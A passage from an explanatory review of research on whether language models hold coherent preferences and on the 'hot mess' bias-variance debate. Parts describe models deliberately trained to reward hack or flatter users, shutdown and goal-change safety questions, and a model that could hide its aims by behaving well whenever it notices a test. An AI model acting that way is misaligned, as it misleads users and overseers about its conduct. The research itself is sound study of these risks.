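| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than model size. The smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it, and the middle model scored highest both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training a small model on a larger one's output may make the small model's values more coherent. Outside this family, reasoning made less difference, and it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score.

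When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose between two versions from the same ladder, such as a good generator and a fair one, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time. If it also prefers the fair generator to a trip to Rome, and the trip to the good generator, its preferences form a cycle. A test using only the original list would miss this cycle because the list contains just one of the two generators. The model can also fail the ladder test without a cycle. If it chooses the fair generator over the trip 90% of the time and the good one over the trip 70% of the time, it usually prefers both to the trip, and all its majority preferences are transitive.

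Even a model that the bell-curve formula fits perfectly could fail in this second way. Suppose the trip has a mean utility of 0 and a spread of 0.5, the fair generator has a mean of 1 and the same spread, and the good generator has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 2. The fair generator would beat the trip 92% of the time, but the good generator would beat it only 72% of the time. With these numbers, the formula also predicts that the good generator would beat the fair one only 54% of the time. GPT-5.4 almost always picks the better version, so large differences in spread are unlikely to explain most of its failures.

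The score is strict, since a model fails on a set if a better version wins even one trial fewer than a worse one. But a model that rejected every generator, however good, would pass, because its win rate would never fall. Ajayi and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, which got the highest score, had notably flat win rates. Across all the models, a version's place on its ladder helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders. The models therefore respond to how good an option is, but not consistently from one comparison to the next.

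### Moral rankings and the order of the question

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, such as physical harm, disloyalty and violations of sanctity. They used six groups of examples, from the most severe to the least, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices (five models, six groups, two orders), each covering all 21 pairs. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first word, so they didn't need to ask each question repeatedly.

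A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets if the model only had to favour the worse wrong in each pair at least half the time. If each of the 21 comparisons were a coin toss, a ranking would fit about one set in 416, so the models were far from random. But only 8 sets fitted a ranking that the model followed at least nine times in ten. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might switch between several transitive rankings, and found that this explanation fitted 13 sets.

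Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of examples, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven wrongs, but ranked it second from last when the same pairs appeared in the opposite order. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but its results still changed in three of six groups. A model that compared only the wrongs would have given the same ranking in both orders.

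Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects more charitably, as the way models express indifference when they have to pick one option. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average the answers from both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split and improves the utility formula's fit. This is reasonable if a model's answers are otherwise consistent. But averaging would also improve the fit if a bias towards one letter affected a model's close decisions, so the better fit doesn't show that the model is indifferent.

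Averaging can even produce a ranking that was never there. Suppose a model gives these answers about harm, unfairness and disloyalty:

| | Harm worse than unfairness | Unfairness worse than disloyalty | Harm worse than disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first order, the model usually ranks harm above unfairness, unfairness above disloyalty, and disloyalty above harm. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. The averages rank harm first, unfairness second and disloyalty third, with no cycle. Wasson and colleagues found something similar when they averaged over all the groups and both orders. Four of the five models had transitive rankings with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings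 from individual sets.

Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgements also change with the order of the options. They turned reasoning off in all five models, and the ladder results suggest that reasoning can make a large difference to some models. There might also be good reasons to rank wrongs differently when the examples are more severe, but that wouldn't explain why the order of presentation matters.

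### Which kinds of incoherence the tests can find

| | Conflicts | Gaps | Randomness | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles among fixed outcomes | Can't tell from indifference | Measured by the spreads | Little drift during a long coding task |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Better options that lose where worse ones win | Visible in the win rates but not in the score | Can lower the score | Not tested |
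| Wasson and colleagues | Cycles among seven wrongs | Can't tell from indifference | Measured by the probabilities | Not tested |

None of the three studies was designed to find preferential gaps, since a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't decline to rank the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat models' growing confidence as a sign of completeness, but an even split of answers can mean either indifference or a gap.

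The ladders could be used to distinguish these cases because they include slightly better versions of the same option. If a model chooses a generator over a trip half the time, and still does so after the generator improves, that is the sign of a gap, but the score counts the unchanged win rate as a pass. A model with many gaps could therefore look highly coherent. Gaps probably don't account for most of the results, because Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1.

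### Whether the utilities guide action

All these tests compare one answer with another. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model's utilities do more than summarise its answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

They also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly in pairwise choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, it named its favourite option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training. Its open answers therefore seem to have shifted somewhat with its new preferences. But naming a painting is still stating a preference, and it doesn't require the model to do anything.

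Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activity carries information about what the model will choose, but not that the model uses a utility when it acts. A doctor can similarly estimate someone's age from an X-ray, although the bones don't use that number for anything.

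Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third.

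Language models acting as judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome went with which:

| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for special effort against ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Offering a model an outcome it preferred didn't reliably improve its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Directly asking for effort worked in 25 of them, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. A larger difference in utility didn't help, and offering to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the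 result.

An expected-utility maximiser would usually respond to these offers. Suppose taking extra care raises its chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points, but the effort itself lowers its utility by 0.2. The better chance is worth 0.1 if it values the prize at 1, and 0.5 if it values the prize at 5, so it should take extra care only for the better prize. If the effort didn't lower its utility at all, it should do its best for any prize it values. The models weren't doing their best, since they improved when someone asked them to.

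The result could also be explained by a model not treating the sponsor as real, or by its having learned to give every user the same quality of work regardless of its preferences. The models did produce worse work when winning would lead to harmful outcomes, which Zhou and Ackerman expected training to have made them avoid. So the consequences of winning had some effect on the work, but this may have been a trained reaction to harmful requests that had little to do with the models' own utilities.

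Models' preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Slama and colleagues didn't test the most capable models because of the cost. Still, their result is the most direct evidence among these studies about how models act, and it counts against treating a well-fitting utility function as a description of what a model is trying to achieve. None of the studies shows a single utility function guiding a model's actions across different settings.

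### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then teach it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers they want, which is called post-training. Mazeika and colleagues used chat models, which have been through both stages, so their results can't show in which stage consistent preferences appeared.

In the ladder test, the base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. Even so, for 99% of ladders, an option's place on the ladder helped to predict whether the base model favoured it. The model seems to start with a general tendency to favour better options, and its choices seem to become more orderly after post-training. But this is a single pair of models, and Ajayi and colleagues scored the base version from the probabilities it gave to each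 answer, so some of the difference may come from the scoring method.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of five small models. In short answers, a model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In long answers, it listed arguments in order of importance. The values behind its choices correlated only weakly with the values it put first in its arguments. Post-training improved the match modestly, but a model could still favour privacy in its choices while putting honesty first in its arguments.

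Post-training also affects which preferences a model has. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied the share of answers that came from each group and used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the answers it sees. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. In group relative policy optimisation, it produces several answers and learns from the rewards they receive.

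On questions covered in training, every sequence of methods amplified the imbalance between the groups. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model would side with that group on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group. Amplification was weakest when the third method came last, and letting the models reason before answering also reduced it. A model trained on conflicting opinions can therefore become more one-sided than its training data, which might make it look more consistent.

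A preference from earlier training can also be hard to remove. When Liu and colleagues gave a one-sided model a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data, it returned to roughly equal agreement with both groups. Direct preference optimisation on the same balanced data changed the model little, and it became neutral only when a clear majority of the answers in the data opposed its view. Some training sequences that included the third method couldn't make strongly one-sided models neutral with any mixture of data. As with the maze agents, the effect of a training stage depended on what the model had already learned. Liu and colleagues measured whose opinions the models adopted, so their results don't show whether post-training removes cycles or makes a utility function fit better.

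### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train for consistency directly. They might ask a model the same question several times, keep the answer it is most confident in, and train it on that answer. Or they might add a misleading hint to a question and train the model to respond as it would without the hint. These methods need few human labels, because the model supplies its own.

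Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency training methods to models that they had deliberately given one of three flaws. Some models had learned to exploit mistakes in how a task is scored (reward hacking). Others gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. A third group was sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with users who were wrong. Across the seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and broad harmful behaviour in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%.

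Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across situations and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. Sycophancy hardly changed when they trained each model on its own answers without choosing between several candidates, but it rose by about 4 percentage points when the model picked the answer it was most confident in, and by about 8 when it revised its own drafts.

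The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. Among Llama models, it increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models but left it almost unchanged in models already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani also note that earlier experiments with two of these methods had better results on sycophancy. Those experiments used models that mostly answered honestly when there was no misleading hint, so the training spread honest answers to the questions with hints. The flawed models were often sycophantic even without a hint, so the same training spread sycophantic answers.

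A sycophantic model's consistent behaviour can produce inconsistent beliefs. Suppose one user tells it that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and another says it is 9. The correct answer is 6, but the model follows the same policy of agreeing each time, so its statements contradict each other.

This kind of training also might not remove a preference cycle. Like the pizza eater, a model could prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and give those same answers every time, whatever the wording and whichever option came first. Its answers would then be as consistent as the training could make them.

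## Whether errors become more or less random as models become more capable

A model that is asked the same question repeatedly can make the same mistake each time or a different one. If it keeps making the same mistake, it may be pursuing a goal of its own. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspects that highly capable systems will mostly fail by making different mistakes each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. This is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent.

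### Sixty entities ranked by intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, non-human organisms, and well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell any of them his hypothesis. He asked those ranking coherence how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

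Among living creatures, among organisations and among models, the second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, while mostly agreeing about intelligence, so Sohl-Dickstein is suspicious of what the coherence question measured. He also suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

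The question about coherence also combined two ideas. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that having one well-defined goal is different from not undermining oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but a company can have many loosely related projects that don't interfere with each other.

Even if the hot mess theory is right, a less coherent system could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein estimates a system's effectiveness by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 40% scores 40. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub finds Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

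### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the theory in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 13, which is 3 too high. This is its bias, and the square of the bias is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The average squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13, which is the sum of the two:

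error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

In this example, variance makes up 4/13 of the error, or about 31%. The fraction would be 0 if the model gave the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers were right on average and wrong only because they varied. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

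They used tasks with a definite target:

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU) | The correct option |
| 500 programming problems (SWE-bench) | Code that passes every automatic test |
| Multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals | The answer that developers want |

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. They did the research in summer 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

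Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues also changed the sample questions that came before the real one, so some of the variance reflects how sensitive a model is to its prompt. In the main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that could not tell which option was correct could therefore give each of the four options 25% every time, and its error would contain no variance.

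### Longer reasoning and more varied mistakes

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. It was also higher for programming problems on which the model took more actions. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers also asked the safety questions without answer options, which left no target to measure bias against. The models' answers still generally varied more when they reasoned for longer.

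Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions rather than the models.

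Testing whether longer reasoning causes the variation would require changing its length deliberately. Hägele and colleagues came close to this when they raised the models' reasoning budgets, which let them reason for longer. Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to notice and correct mistakes. So extra reasoning doesn't seem to make mistakes more random in itself. Instead, a model may reason for an unusually long time because it is already stuck.

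### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion weights. They grouped questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easiest questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, because bias fell faster with size than variance did, though this trend was noisy.

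RobertM accuses the paper of emphasising the results that fit its story. He thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. In another family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence on general knowledge fell with size in four of five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replies that more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of the three settings, but one of those is his survey and the other is an experiment with tiny models that don't use ordinary language. The evidence for actual language models is mixed, and in a revised summary of their work Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They say their most robust finding is the link between error-incoherence and the length of reasoning and action.

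### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues used the experiment with tiny models to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a program that moves a point in small steps towards the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl, which is much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict each step from the current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

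The larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

But the variance in this experiment differs from that in the others because it must come from the different starting points. The networks always chose the most probable next symbol, so running one twice from the same place would have given the same path. Suppose a network always stopped one unit short of the bottom, whichever side it came from. Its final positions would average out to the bottom, so all its error would count as variance, although it failed in the same way each time.

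RobertM objects that a small network has high bias because it can't follow the path, not because it is pursuing a wrong goal. If so, the fall in bias shows that larger networks are more able, but it is little evidence about which goals a capable system would pursue.

### How error-incoherence can rise when variance falls

Suppose a small model and a larger one answer the same questions:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
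|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The larger model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is 60%, up from 25% for the smaller model, because its bias has fallen even further. Someone who saw only the rise in error-incoherence might think the larger model was more erratic.

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. If we averaged the larger model's answers in groups of six, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 60% to 20%. But this method doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

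For a test that a model either passes or fails, the measure has an even odder property. If the model passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). So

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

If a model's pass rate on a test rises from 20% to 80%, its error-incoherence on that test also rises from 20% to 80%, just because the model improved. The programming problems consist of tests like this. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the average pass rate, weighted by how often the model fails each test.

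This also means that error-incoherence doesn't have to rise when a model makes more mistakes. If the model's pass rate on a single test falls from 80% to 20% as the task gets harder, its error-incoherence falls too. Another commenter on RobertM's post thinks it trivially obvious that error-incoherence rises on more complex tasks, because models make more mistakes on them. But the example shows that the increase Hägele and colleagues found for longer tasks wasn't inevitable.

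### A target is not a preference

Hägele and colleagues compare a model's answers with a target that someone else has chosen, whereas the theorems are about whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. An agent can therefore be coherent by one standard and incoherent by the other.

Suppose a nutritionist decides that the correct ranking of pizza toppings, from best to worst, is onion, pineapple, mushroom, and asks the pizza eater about each pair 30 times. The pizza eater always agrees with the nutritionist on two of the pairs but always chooses mushroom over onion. All her error is bias, so her error-incoherence is 0, even though her preferences form a cycle.

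Suppose a delivery robot is indifferent between two routes and picks one at random, but its owner has marked only one as correct. A single utility function fits the robot's preferences, yet the robot fails half the time and its error-incoherence is 50%. Another commenter on RobertM's post adds that in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose moves at random. A player who did this perfectly could look highly incoherent.

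*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models obey the law of total probability, an approach that is closer to the theorems and doesn't need a target. If the mountaineer thinks a storm is 30% likely and her barometer is right 80% of the time, the law requires her to put the chance of the barometer falling at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. If she said 50% every time, her answers would be incoherent but have no variance. Of the seven models tested, two came within about 2 percentage points of obeying the law on average. Others had inconsistencies that remained when the questions were worded differently, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them.

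One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* accepted part of this criticism, agreeing in a reply to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Part of their reasoning is that very few of all possible systems consistently optimise anything. RobertM replies, with an argument written by the language model Claude, that very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves it. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says his point is that developers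 have to work for every useful property. This doesn't settle whether developers will get AIs to pursue goals reliably before or after they give them the right goals.

RobertM also objects that a model could hide its real aims during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. He is right about the definition, but those failures would be measured only if the model acted on its aims during the test. If it behaved well whenever it noticed a test, the only measured errors might be ordinary slips.

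A commenter who defends the paper argues that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would know how to pursue that goal. A system that picked a new goal at random each day would struggle to finish anything. Mostly random errors are therefore some evidence that a system is not both capable and pursuing a wrong goal, though the commenter calls them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

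The argument about accidents doesn't cover mistakes in the training goal. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of bias to dominate as the other errors shrink, and they think their tasks contained little of it.

### Random failures and longer tasks

Another commenter on RobertM's post finds it ridiculous to suggest that agents are becoming less coherent when AI companies are so eager to do well on METR's benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has grown quickly, and a model that keeps straying from a long task can't finish it.

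However, METR's estimate depends on how often a model succeeds, not on how its failures vary. Suppose one model always completes half of the day-long tasks it is given and never completes the other half, while a second model has an even chance of completing each task. Both succeed half the time, but the first model's error-incoherence is 0% and the second's is 50%.

A model can also complete longer tasks while its failures remain entirely random. Like the incoherent agent in the race, a model that slips at random on 1% of its steps has about an even chance of getting through 69 of them. If it halves its rate of slips, it has the same chance of getting through about 138. To find out whether a model's failures are random or systematic, researchers would have to run it many times on the same long tasks and see whether it goes wrong in the same way.
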